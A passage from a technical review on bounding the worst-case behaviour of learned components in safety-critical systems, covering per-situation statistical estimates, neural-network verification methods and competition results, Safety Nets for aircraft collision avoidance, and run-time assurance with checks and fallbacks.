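CUBICS, the method of Herd and colleagues, can work with much less data for each situation. They designed it for components that run in "shadow mode", where engineers record the outputs but the vehicle does not act on them. For each situation, the method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real results. Their detector found 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, so the estimate is 6 out of 24, or 25 percent. The method also gives an uncertainty, which is 2 divided by the total number of real and imaginary cases. This is 0.083 for the 22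 people in fog and 0.0005 for the 4,242 people in clear daylight.

In rain at night, the detector found 218 of 375 people, or 58 percent, compared with 65 percent overall. When Herd and colleagues combined the situations into a single figure, they got the same average as simple pooling gives, but with 21 times the uncertainty.

The figures are estimates, not lower bounds, and they depend on correct labels for the weather. Herd and colleagues tested this by moving some of the clear-daylight results into other situations, and concluded that such errors mainly blur the differences between situations. The effect on rare situations could be worse. If 1 percent of the people in clear daylight were labeled "fog at dawn or dusk", these mislabeled people would outnumber the real cases by about two to one. By the method's formulas, the estimate for fog would then be too high, rising from 25 to about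 51 percent, and its uncertainty would be understated, falling from 0.083 to 0.030.

The number of situations also grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no conditions produce over a million combinations, most of which would have few or no test cases. Herd and colleagues suggest grouping related situations, and acknowledge that the method cannot account for conditions nobody has thought of.

### Rare violations that come together

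Aviation's one-in-a-billion guideline already accepts some probability of catastrophe, and hardware can fail at any time. One can therefore argue that it would be unreasonable to demand certainty only from learned components, and that the safety analysis could treat the probability of violating a value bound like any other failure probability.

The main objection to such a bound is that the same average failure rate can describe very different patterns of failure. *Probabilistic Safe WCET Estimation for Weakly Hard Real-Time Systems at Design Stages* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vehicle's throttle controller that can miss three deadlines out of 20, but might cause a collision if it misses a fourth. If each deadline has an independent 1 percent chance of being missed, about one in 23,000 groups of 20 contains four or more misses. If misses always fill a whole group,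 the average is still 1 percent, but all 20 deadlines are missed in one group out of 100.

Wrongly assuming that runs are independent can also hide a failure that is certain to happen. Bozhko and colleagues consider a program that cycles through four paths, which take about 10, 20, 30 and 40 units of time. A second, lower-priority program needs 110 units by time 200, and the first program runs four times before then. Those four runs always take a total of at least 92 units, which leaves at most 108 for the second program, so it always misses its deadline. Yet a calculation that treats the runs as independent, using a correct probability curve for each run, gives the second program about a 25 percent chance of meeting its deadline. Bozhko and colleagues propose a stricter definition of pWCET that does justify treating runs as independent, and they checked their proofs by computer. To use it,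 an engineer has to show that the curve meets the definition.

For the vehicle's path check, a violation rate of one in a million could mean any of the following:

| Violations in a row | Duration | Average time between clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 seconds | 28 hours |
| 20 | 2 seconds | 23 days |
| 36,000 | 1 hour | 114 years |

These times assume continuous driving. A single bad answer every 28 hours may be harmless if the vehicle waits for several answers to agree. Two seconds of bad answers every 23 days is much more dangerous, because a car at motorway speed travels about 60 metres in two seconds. A designer who relies on the average rate therefore also needs a limit on how long violations can continue. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean make the same point about timing, noting that many safety-critical systems can survive a few consecutive overruns but not a long series. They found little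 research on reconciling this with probabilistic run times.

Estimating each situation separately helps only if failures within a situation are independent. Herd and colleagues make this assumption, but warn that failures may cluster under more specific conditions, such as when people wear dark clothing at night. A detector that misses such a person in one frame will probably miss the same person in the next.

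## Can a lower bound be proved from the network itself?

The statistical methods treat a network as a black box, although engineers can read all its parameters. Static timing analysis bounds a program's running time by examining the program instead of running it, and neural-network verification bounds a network's outputs in a similar way. The engineer supplies a trained network and a set of permitted inputs, and the tool computes a lower bound on the output that holds for every input in the set. If the output measures value, this is a worst-case value bound.

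### A network small enough to check by hand

Most verification tools work best on networks made of ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero. The following network has two inputs and two ReLUs:

y = 3 − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a)

Suppose a and b are readings from two distance sensors, each between 0 and 1, and y is a value that falls as the readings diverge. An engineer wants to know how low y can go.

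The simplest method, interval propagation, sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Since a and b lie between 0 and 1, a − b lies between −1 and 1, and so does b − a. Each ReLU then outputs a value between 0 and 1. The network subtracts both outputs from 3 to get y, so y is always at least 3 − 1 − 1 = 1.

This bound is safe but not tight. The two ReLUs can never both output 1, because a − b and b − a cannot both be positive. Interval propagation misses this because it handles each ReLU separately, just as a timing tool may include a path that no real execution can take.

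The engineer can get a better bound by splitting the problem into two cases. If a is at least b, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 1, so y is at least 2. If a is less than b, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 1, so y is again at least 2. These cases cover every input, and y equals 2 when a is 1 and b is 0, so 2 is the true minimum.

Testing would probably miss it. The output comes within 0.01 of its minimum only if the readings differ by at least 0.99, which is true of one in 10,000 uniformly random pairs. The chance that a thousand random tests include such a pair is

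1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 10 percent

The smallest result in a thousand tests would typically be about 2.03, and the tester could not tell how much lower y could go.

### Lines, splits and exact answers

Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, so it acts as a two-way branch even if the network's code has no branches. A network with 300 ReLUs can therefore have up to 2^300 cases. To avoid checking most of them, tools look for a tight bound on the output before splitting the problem into cases.

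Linear relaxation encloses each ReLU between straight lines. If the ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

In the example, l is −1 and u is 1, so the first ReLU outputs at most (a − b + 1)/2 and the second at most (b − a + 1)/2. When the tool adds these bounds, a and b cancel and leave 1, so y is at least 2. This is the true minimum, and the tool finds it without splitting because the lines preserve the connection between the two ReLUs.

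Relaxation usually leaves a gap. The minimum of this network is 2.5, which it reaches when a − b is 0.5:

y = 3 − ReLU(a − b) + 2 × ReLU(a − b − 0.5)

Interval propagation gives a bound of only 2. Linear relaxation needs a line above the first ReLU, as before, and a line below the second. Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 stays on or below a ReLU, so the tool can choose the slope that gives the best bound. Here that slope is one quarter, and the bound is 2.25. If the tool then splits on whether a − b is positive, it no longer needs to approximate the first ReLU. The bound is 3 in the negative case and 2.5 in the positive case, so the overall bound is 2.5, which is exact.

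In branch and bound, the tool computes a lower bound on the network's output over the whole input set. If that bound is too low, the tool divides the set and keeps dividing only the parts whose bounds are still too low. The lowest bound among the current parts is valid for the whole set, so an engineer who runs out of time still has a safe bound, though perhaps a loose one.

Other tools encode the whole network for an exact solver. One approach gives each undecided ReLU a variable that is 0 if the ReLU blocks its input and 1 if it passes the input on. The tool then solves the encoded problem with integer programming, which timing tools also use to find the longest path.

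### From one collision-avoidance system to thousands of tasks

The best-known early results concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Engineers had calculated a table of the best advice for each situation, but even a heavily reduced version took up more than 2 gigabytes. Researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less memory. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five numbers about the positions and motion of the two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict".

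In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues applied a new solver, Reluplex, to ten properties of these networks. One property is that a network must never choose "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, call Reluplex the first solver of its type designed specifically for deep neural networks. Reluplex could verify small networks, but its running time grew exponentially with network size. Individual checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

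These checks are now routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu tasks within the limit of 116 seconds per task. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. The winning tool needed about two seconds for many of the tasks.

The competition's main track had 3,373 tasks, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a GPU. It settled 3,164 tasks, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its two developers created it in two months with an AI coding assistant. These are some of the winner's results:

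| Task | Adjustable numbers in the network | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Power-grid settings | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
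| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The overall rate of 94 percent is somewhat inflated, because almost a third of the tasks concern text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, and the winner settled all of those. Without them, its rate is 91 percent. The number of parameters is also a poor predictor of difficulty. The tool proved all 18 properties of the largest network but left 77 of 200 unsettled for much smaller vision transformers, which contain operations harder to enclose between lines than ReLUs.

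The power-grid tasks come closest to the value bound that Agrawal and colleagues asked for. A network predicts settings for generators and power lines, and a second, fixed part calculates how far those settings violate physical and safety limits, such as line capacity. The tool then tries to prove that the worst violation stays within a tolerance for every electricity demand in a given range. This works because engineers can write a formula for how good the network's answer is.

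### How hard is the problem?

Deciding whether any permitted input makes a ReLU network's output fall below a given number is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a suspected bad input by running the network on it, but finding one may take a very long time. The problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT, which involves choosing "true" or "false" for each variable so that every clause in a list holds, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true".

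A network can represent such a list. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For the example clause, the network computes

ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃)

If every variable is exactly 0 or 1, the term for each clause is 0 when the clause holds and 1 when it does not. To rule out in-between values, the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x, which is 0 only if x is 0 or 1. The output is the sum of all these terms. It can reach zero only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution, so proving that the output always stays above zero also proves that there is no solution.

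The competition included 100 problems encoded in a similar way, with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all of them.

NP-completeness does not prove that verification takes exponential time, because nobody has proved whether fast methods exist for NP-complete problems. Researchers who wanted stronger conclusions often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT needs exponential time. "The Exponential Time Refutation" (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026), a post in *Computational Complexity*, reported that OpenAI proved the hypothesis false in October 2026.

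The refutation does not make large networks easy to verify. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n) for n variables. With a million variables, √log n is about 3.7, so the exponent is still more than 250,000.

It does affect some theoretical claims about verification. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) concluded that simple enumeration is "basically best possible" with respect to the number of inputs. Such claims normally rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so this one has probably lost its support.

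*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) finds that adding random noise to a network's weights does not make exact verification easy, so the hard cases are not just rare exceptions that a small change would remove. In contrast, adding a little random noise to the problem does speed up some algorithms with very slow worst cases, such as the standard simplex method for linear problems.

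All these results concern exact answers in the worst case, and a designer may not need an exact answer. If the safety argument requires an output of at least 4 and a tool has proved that the output is always at least 5, it does not matter that the true minimum might be 6.

### Networks that are easier to bound

Engineers can also train or design a network so that simple methods give tight bounds. Certified training does this by passing ranges of values through the network during training. For each training image, the algorithm calculates the worst error that small changes to the pixels might cause, then adjusts the network to reduce both this error and the ordinary one.

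The competition included six image classifiers trained in this way, and the table shows four of them. The "permitted change" is the most that each colour value may rise or fall on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Pictures and network | Permitted change | Correct on original pictures | Provably correct despite any such change | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
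| CIFAR-10, wide | 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, standard | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes, and ordinary networks classify well over 90 percent of them correctly. A guarantee against changes of 2 therefore lowers accuracy by roughly ten percentage points, and a guarantee against changes of 8 lowers it by more than 30. The networks are hard to compare because the time limit left some cases undecided. The wide network has the lower proved figure, but its true figure could be anywhere from 60.3 to 74.6 percent, compared with 66.0 to 72.6 percent for the standard one.

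Even the best of these figures would be far too low for the vehicle's path check. A component that is provably right 66 percent of the time scores slightly less than half a point on the vehicle's scale. The percentage is also an average over test pictures, so, like any other test result, it may not hold when conditions change.

Another option is to limit how fast the output can change. A Lipschitz limit is a number L such that if no input changes by more than d, the output changes by at most L × d. In the first example above, each of the two differences, a − b and b − a, can change by at most 2d, so L = 4 is a safe limit. (The true limit is 2, because one ReLU is always blocked.)

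With such a limit, ordinary tests can prove a bound. Suppose an engineer tests the network at 121 points, with a and b each taking the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the lowest output is 2. Every permitted input is within 0.05 of a tested point in both readings, so y is at least 2 − 4 × 0.05 = 1.8 everywhere. But a grid with the same spacing would need 161,051 points for five inputs and about 26 billion for ten.

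Designers can keep L small by restricting the network's weights, but the network then cannot give very different answers to similar inputs. This reduces accuracy when only a few pixels distinguish a distant pedestrian from a post.

Monotone networks are the easiest to bound. A network is monotone in an input if raising that input never lowers the output. For example, a car's stopping distance rises with speed and falls with grip. If a network that estimates this distance is guaranteed to do the same, evaluating it once at the highest speed and lowest grip gives its largest possible estimate.

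A designer can force a ReLU network to be monotone by allowing only non-negative weights, after reversing the sign of inputs such as grip. Such a network can represent only relationships that are straight or get steeper. This suits stopping distance, which rises increasingly fast with speed, but not a quantity that levels off. Ordinary training does not reliably produce monotone networks. In a competition benchmark that checked ACAS Xu networks for monotonicity, four tools found violations in all 50 tasks. Monotonicity is of little use for images, since making a pixel brighter does not consistently make a pedestrian more or less likely.

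### Checking every point on a grid

A grid of tests can support a guarantee without a Lipschitz limit if the system only uses points on the grid. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center apply this idea to simplified open-source versions of ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu. They call the result a Safety Net.

One approach is to train networks to reproduce the original tables, then run them on every grid point and store the table's answer in a list of exceptions wherever the two disagree. The system checks this list first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The combined system therefore agrees with the original table at every grid point.

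| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs per network | 3 | 4 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions (approximate) | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Memory for the whole system | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

The conventional tables for ACAS X need at least 4 GiB, and a current flight-management computer may have 512 MB of memory. The researchers trained and tested the network on the same points. This would normally be a serious mistake, but here the network never has to handle a point it has not seen. A less accurate network is just as safe but needs a longer list of exceptions.

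The guarantee is weaker between grid points. When two aircraft meet, their positions almost never match a grid point, so the system uses the nearest one. In the horizontal system, neighbouring angles are 9 degrees apart, and the two longest distances are 48,000 and 56,000 feet. The distance the system uses for another aircraft can therefore be off by up to 4,000 feet, and the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. The exhaustive check proves the advice right only for the grid point, not for the aircraft's actual position. The original tables reduce this problem by interpolating between neighbouring points.

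Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier Safety Net, from 2021, that covered the space between the points. Its developers divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and tried to prove that the network's advice agreed with the table throughout each box. They used linear relaxation first, then exact solvers for the boxes it left undecided. Any box without a proof went on the list of exceptions. This guarantee was stronger, but it covered only fixed aircraft speeds and a single value for the time until closest approach.

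Both versions treat the table's answers as correct, so the Safety Net will reproduce any error in the table. Correct individual answers also do not show that a whole sequence of advice avoids a collision. The simplified systems are much smaller than the real one. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the full specification of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points per network, compared with 53,792 in their horizontal system, so a production version would need much more memory.

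This method suits a component with three or four inputs, but not one that receives camera images, because there are too many possible images to check. There is also no table to check them against, because a table with the right answer for every image would already do the network's job.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Many verification tools calculate as if the network used exact arithmetic. Real networks usually use floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits, so the computer may round the result of each operation. The answer can depend on the order of the operations. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 if the computer does the addition first, but 1 if it does the subtraction first. Two processors can therefore get slightly different outputs from the same network.

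An engineer can allow for rounding error in a numerical output with a small safety margin, if they know how large the error can be. Rounding error is more serious for a classifier whose two highest scores are almost equal, because a tiny error can change the answer.

The competition's earlier rules accepted a counterexample even if it broke the stated limits by a small amount, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another got credit for disproving it. The 2026 rules require the input to obey the limits exactly. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still gets full points, but the result does not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no such rule can settle borderline cases independently of the software that runs the network.

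The developers of PyRAT, which came third, say its results on ordinary processors account for floating-point rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) goes further and treats the network's program code as the thing to verify. It provides 912 pieces of code with known verdicts, from single operations to complete networks, for testing whether verification tools are correct.

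Verifiers also have bugs. In the main track, eight of the 13 tools produced a total of 1,135 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool, Agate, accounted for 955 of them, and its developer blames a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. But NeuralSAT, which came fourth, produced 94. Even the winner had one, in a benchmark whose designers had planted counterexamples that are hard to find. Vibecheck, the tool written with an AI assistant, had none.

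A false counterexample wastes an engineer's time, but a false proof is harder to detect and could put an unsafe system into service. In the vision-transformer tasks, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while the winner managed only 123. ACT may be better at these tasks, but it gave ten wrong results elsewhere. The organisers can usually expose a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, and the designers of these tasks had already removed most pictures for which they could find one.

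A better safeguard would be for each verifier to write out its proof, so that a separate and much simpler program could check every step. Ladner and colleagues make this a long-term goal for the competition.

### What should the tool prove?

An engineer has to specify what a verifier should prove, even if the verifier has no bugs and accounts for every rounding error. For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness, which means that the network assigns the same class to every image sufficiently close to a given one.

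Such proofs cover far more cases than testing could. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. If each may rise or fall by up to 2, a single proof can cover 5^3,072 pictures, a number with 2,148 digits. But the number of all possible pictures of that size has 7,399 digits, so the proof covers only a minute fraction of them. Two photographs of the same pedestrian, taken a tenth of a second apart, will usually differ by more than 2 in many places, so a proof about the first will usually not apply to the second.

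Camera movements are more realistic than arbitrary changes to pixels, but current proofs cover only very small movements. In one competition benchmark, a robot's camera moves or turns slightly indoors. The winner proved 93 of 100 properties and found six violations. The permitted movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, which a robot at walking pace covers in less than ten microseconds.

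A network can also be robust without being correct. If it mistakes a pedestrian for a post, a tool may be able to prove that it makes the same mistake for every similar picture. Researchers avoid this by requiring the correct label rather than just a constant one, but somebody has to supply that label, which is possible for test pictures but not for the pictures the camera takes in use.

A designer needs a proof that the network reports a pedestrian whenever there is one. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that verifiers have a formal language, VNN-LIB, for stating properties. An engineer can use it to say that a pixel lies between two brightness levels or that one output must exceed another, but not that the picture contains a pedestrian. The National Academies say that methods for proving robustness cover only narrow kinds of change and do not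 scale to large, deep networks, which leaves testing as the main way to verify such networks. The proofs for VGG-16 suggest that scale is becoming less of an obstacle, but they still cover only small changes to known pictures.

Generating the pictures can avoid the need for the missing definition. In another competition benchmark, a learned generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws the view from a car with another vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats both networks as one, with only five inputs, and tries to prove that the estimate stays close to the input distance. The winner proved eight of these properties, found violations of 12 and left one unsettled.

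With an image generator, the engineer can state a precise property about vehicles rather than pixels, but a proof of that property covers only the images the generator can produce. If the generator learned from photographs taken in clear weather, it may be unable to produce a vehicle in fog, and the proof would then not cover fog. To use the result as a worst-case value bound, the engineer would also have to show that the generator, itself a learned component, can produce every view the camera might capture in the operating domain.

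## Can run-time checks and a fallback guarantee the bound?

A run-time check tests only the output that the system is about to use, whereas a proof about a network has to cover every input the network may receive. If the output fails the check, the system discards it and uses a fallback, which is a simpler component or action that engineers have assured separately.

Lui Sha presented this idea in 2001 as the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. Engineers now call the wider practice run-time assurance.

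### Using a program that nobody has verified

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the idea with a sorting task. Engineers have verified Bubble Sort, which is simple but slow, but could not verify a faster, more complicated program. The faster program runs first, but it can rearrange the list only through a verified routine that cannot add, delete or alter items. When the program finishes, a check goes through the list once to confirm that the items are in order. If they are not, or if a timer runs out before the program finishes, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead.

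The final list is correct whatever the fast program does. For a million items, the check needs only 999,999 comparisons, while Bubble Sort may need about 500 billion.

The same reasoning gives a worst-case value bound. Suppose a monitor measures the value of each output correctly and rejects everything below a threshold b, and the fallback always yields at least f. An accepted output is worth at least b, and a rejected one leads to the fallback, so

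guaranteed value = min(b, f)

Engineers can rely on this guarantee without knowing anything about the learned component, but it cannot exceed what the fallback provides alone. If the fallback guarantees a value of 4, a threshold of 6 for accepting the learned output still guarantees only 4, and a threshold of 3 lowers the guarantee to 3. The learned component can still make the system faster or improve its typical results.

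The learned component, the check and the fallback must also all finish before the deadline. Suppose the deadline is 100 milliseconds, and the learned component takes at most 40, the check 5 and the fallback 50. The total is at most 95, so the fallback will finish in time. If the learned component could take 46, the total could reach 101 and the fallback might finish too late.

A timer removes the need to bound the learned component's running time. The fallback must start by 50 milliseconds and the check takes 5, so the system can abandon any output that is not ready at 45. With a second processor, the fallback could start immediately and be ready at 50 milliseconds in any case, although programs on neighbouring cores can slow each other down.

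In the two-stage example from Agrawal and colleagues' model, a run-time check and a fallback can replace the missing bound on a network's output value. Suppose P1 is a conventional algorithm that guarantees 6 points in 30 time units, and P2 is a network that typically yields 6 points in 10 units but has no known minimum. The system runs P2, spends 1 unit checking that the output is worth at least 6 points, and runs P1 if it is not. This guarantees 6 points within 41 units. Running Q2 as the second stage then guarantees the target of 10 points, typically after 31 units and at most after 61. With a trusted minimum of 4 points for P2, these times were 30 and 60 units.

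Sha also requires that faults in the unverified component cannot corrupt the fallback or the software that switches to it. For example, a network must not be able to overwrite the monitor's memory. The fallback must also get processor time when it needs it.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

The min(b, f) guarantee depends on a check that is always right. Some problems allow such a check even when finding the answer is hard. For example, *Learning-assisted schedulability analysis* (Baruah, Ekberg and Sudvarg, 2025) describes networks trained to decide whether a set of recurring tasks will always meet its deadlines on one processor. A system that accepts new work while running may have to answer this question quickly.

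They began with an ordinary classifier. For sets of four tasks, it was right more than 95 percent of the time, but it approved 1.8 percent of the generated sets although they could miss a deadline. The researchers consider any rate above zero unacceptable for a safety-critical system, so they changed what the network had to produce. Instead of a verdict, it now predicts a response time R for each task, and a conventional program tests whether

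R ≥ C + the sum, over all higher-priority tasks j, of ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ

C is the task's own WCET, and Tⱼ is the shortest interval between two runs of task j. The brackets mean rounding up. The right-hand side is the most work the processor might have to do before the task finishes, so if the inequality holds, the task finishes within R.

Suppose there are three tasks, in order of priority:

| Task | WCET | Shortest interval between runs, and deadline |
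|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 |

If the network predicts a worst response time of 11 for task 3, the check finds that task 1 can run three times in that period and task 2 twice. With task 3's own work, the total is 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 units. This fits within 11, so task 3 will meet its deadline of 12. The true worst response time is 10, so the prediction proves that the deadline is met even though it is too high. A prediction of 9 fails the check, because the work again comes to 10. For this reason, the researchers penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates during training.

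The predicted times serve as a certificate, which is evidence a simple program can check. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Baruah and colleagues show that, if the check must run in polynomial time, their method applies to exactly the schedulability problems in NP.

Deciding whether a set of tasks will always meet its deadlines is in NP under fixed-priority scheduling, but almost certainly not under earliest-deadline-first scheduling, where the task with the nearest deadline runs next. Under earliest-deadline-first, one overloaded interval is enough to show that the tasks can miss a deadline, but showing that they never do may require checking exponentially many intervals. Similarly, one input is enough to show that a neural network violates a bound, but proving that no input does may require checking exponentially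 many cases.

With the check in place, the system never approved an unsafe set. It did reject many safe ones:

| Test | Correct decisions after checking | Unsafe sets approved |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tasks | 82.7% | 0 |
| Up to 20 tasks | at least 72.1% | 0 |
| 4 tasks, generated differently from the training data | 66.1% | 0 |

The system approved 74.1 percent of the sets that should have been approved for four tasks, and over half for 20 tasks. The last row of the table is the most interesting for safety because its test data differed from the training data. This distribution shift would undermine a statistical guarantee, but here it only caused more rejections.

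The network's speed advantage is less clear. On a Raspberry Pi 4, the network and check never took longer than 0.63 milliseconds. Exact analysis took up to 25 milliseconds, but its average was less than a thousandth of that, so it was usually faster than the network. The network's advantage on this processor is that its running time hardly varies.

Even a perfect check needs a fallback. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system in which learned models propose actions, explicit rules can veto them, and validated physics software makes the final decision. In one application, the system sets up airflow simulations for aircraft shapes it has not seen before. The share of simulations that converged on a solution rose from under 1 percent to 74 percent over 100 cases. In the other 26 cases, a check can stop an engineer from relying on a bad result, but f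 is zero unless there is another way to get a good one.

### Checking where a command leads

A steering or braking command comes with no certificate that the system could check to confirm the command is correct. Sha points out that the system can still execute the command if it can establish that the fallback could recover afterwards.

Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second and can always brake at 6 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

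v²/2a = 900/12 = 75 metres

A monitor checks the learned controller's command every tenth of a second. With an obstacle 80 metres ahead, the controller commands the car to hold its speed. After a tenth of a second the car would be 77 metres away and could still stop, so the monitor allows the command. At the next check, the same command would bring the car to 74 metres, which is too close to stop in time. The monitor rejects the command and brakes, and the car stops with 2 metres to spare.

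*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes states that currently break no rule from states in which the system can remain safe indefinitely. A car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but it is not in the second group because it can no longer avoid a crash. The monitor has to keep the system in that second group, whose size depends on how capable the fallback is. According to Sha, the Boeing 777's sophisticated normal flight controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions in which a secondary controller, based on the 747's well-understood control laws, can keep it stable.

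The best-documented success is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up. When that path comes too close to the terrain, the system carries out the manoeuvre. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

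The pilot in that case was human, but the monitor does not depend on who or what is flying. Hobbs and colleagues therefore note that engineers can change the main controller without repeating the safety verification. This is a large advantage for learned components, because retraining a network usually invalidates earlier test results.

The guarantee depends on the model of the physical system. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 150 metres to stop, and a monitor set for 75 metres will intervene too late. Engineers can always use the wet-road braking rate, which makes the car slower, or they can measure the road's grip, in which case the safety argument must also cover that measurement.

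### Systems that cannot stop

A car can usually stop as its fallback, but an aircraft in flight must reach some other condition that it can maintain, such as circling in clear airspace. For a spacecraft near another one, Hobbs and colleagues describe two options that require no thrust. The spacecraft can hold a fixed position ahead of or behind the other craft on the same orbit, or follow an ellipse around the other craft at a safe distance.

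Such conditions are safe only for a limited time. Someone or something has to land a circling aircraft before it runs out of fuel. If only the learned component could find the runway, circling just delays the problem. Stopping a car in a motorway lane is also dangerous, so f may be lower there than one would expect of a fallback.

### When there is nothing to check against

The car's braking check requires the distance to the obstacle. If a learned detector has missed a pedestrian, the monitor will calculate that the road is clear and approve the command. Run-time assurance can protect against a bad learned controller, but it can protect against bad perception only if it has another source of information.

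No label comes with the camera's picture during use, so a monitor for perception has to rely on indirect signs. The picture may look unlike the training data, or the network's scores may be unusually close together. A monitor that uses such signs will sometimes miss a mistake. If the component wrongly reports "clear" with probability q, and the monitor misses a share m of those mistakes, then

probability that the system accepts a wrong "clear" = q × m

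On the vehicle's points scale, a monitor that misses one mistake in ten adds one point. To raise a three-point component to nine, it can miss only one mistake in a million. By the 3/n rule, confirming that rate with 95 percent confidence requires the monitor to catch all of about 3 million mistakes. The component makes one mistake per 1,000 answers, so collecting that many takes 3 billion answers. Establishing nine points by testing the whole system directly takes the same number, so the monitor may make the system much safer without reducing the testing needed to demonstrate it.

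m must be the fraction of the component's own mistakes that the monitor misses. A monitor may easily recognise a picture of a kitchen as unsuitable for a driving system and still miss the fog that hides a cyclist.

An out-of-distribution detector looks for inputs that differ from the training data. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, bases such detectors on conformal prediction and evaluates them on airport images, driving data and an underwater vehicle. In its basic form, the method scores each picture for strangeness. With 999 familiar pictures for comparison, the detector might raise an alarm whenever the new picture is among the ten strangest of the 1,000. If the new picture comes from the same source as the others, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent.

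This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar pictures, but a safety argument needs a limit on misses on unfamiliar ones. The method can't provide that limit because it assumes nothing about what unfamiliar pictures look like, so miss rates have to come from tests. Researchers commonly set a detector so that 95 percent of familiar pictures pass, then count how many unfamiliar ones also pass. Even if only 5 percent did, and every mistake came from an unfamiliar picture, the detector would add just 1.3 points. The 95 percent setting would also give a vehicle that checks its path ten times a second about 1,800 false alarms an hour.

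Detectors miss some novelties because, according to the National Academies, a network represents only the aspects of a picture that it needs for its training task. For example, a classifier trained to tell cars from buses might represent little more than length and height, in which case the detector would miss a horse-drawn carriage the size of a car. Training on more varied data helps, but nobody can be sure that the data vary in every way that will matter.

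Engineers can estimate a detector's miss rate by withholding some known kinds of object from training, then checking whether the detector flags them. The estimate is valid only if those objects are representative of the unfamiliar ones the detector will meet in use, which the committee says nobody can test before deployment. The component's own confidence cannot replace an independent monitor. Grosvenor and colleagues argue that a network can be confidently wrong about conditions it has never seen, and that its confidence estimate is unreliable in the same conditions as its answer.

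### Classifiers that may answer "I don't know"

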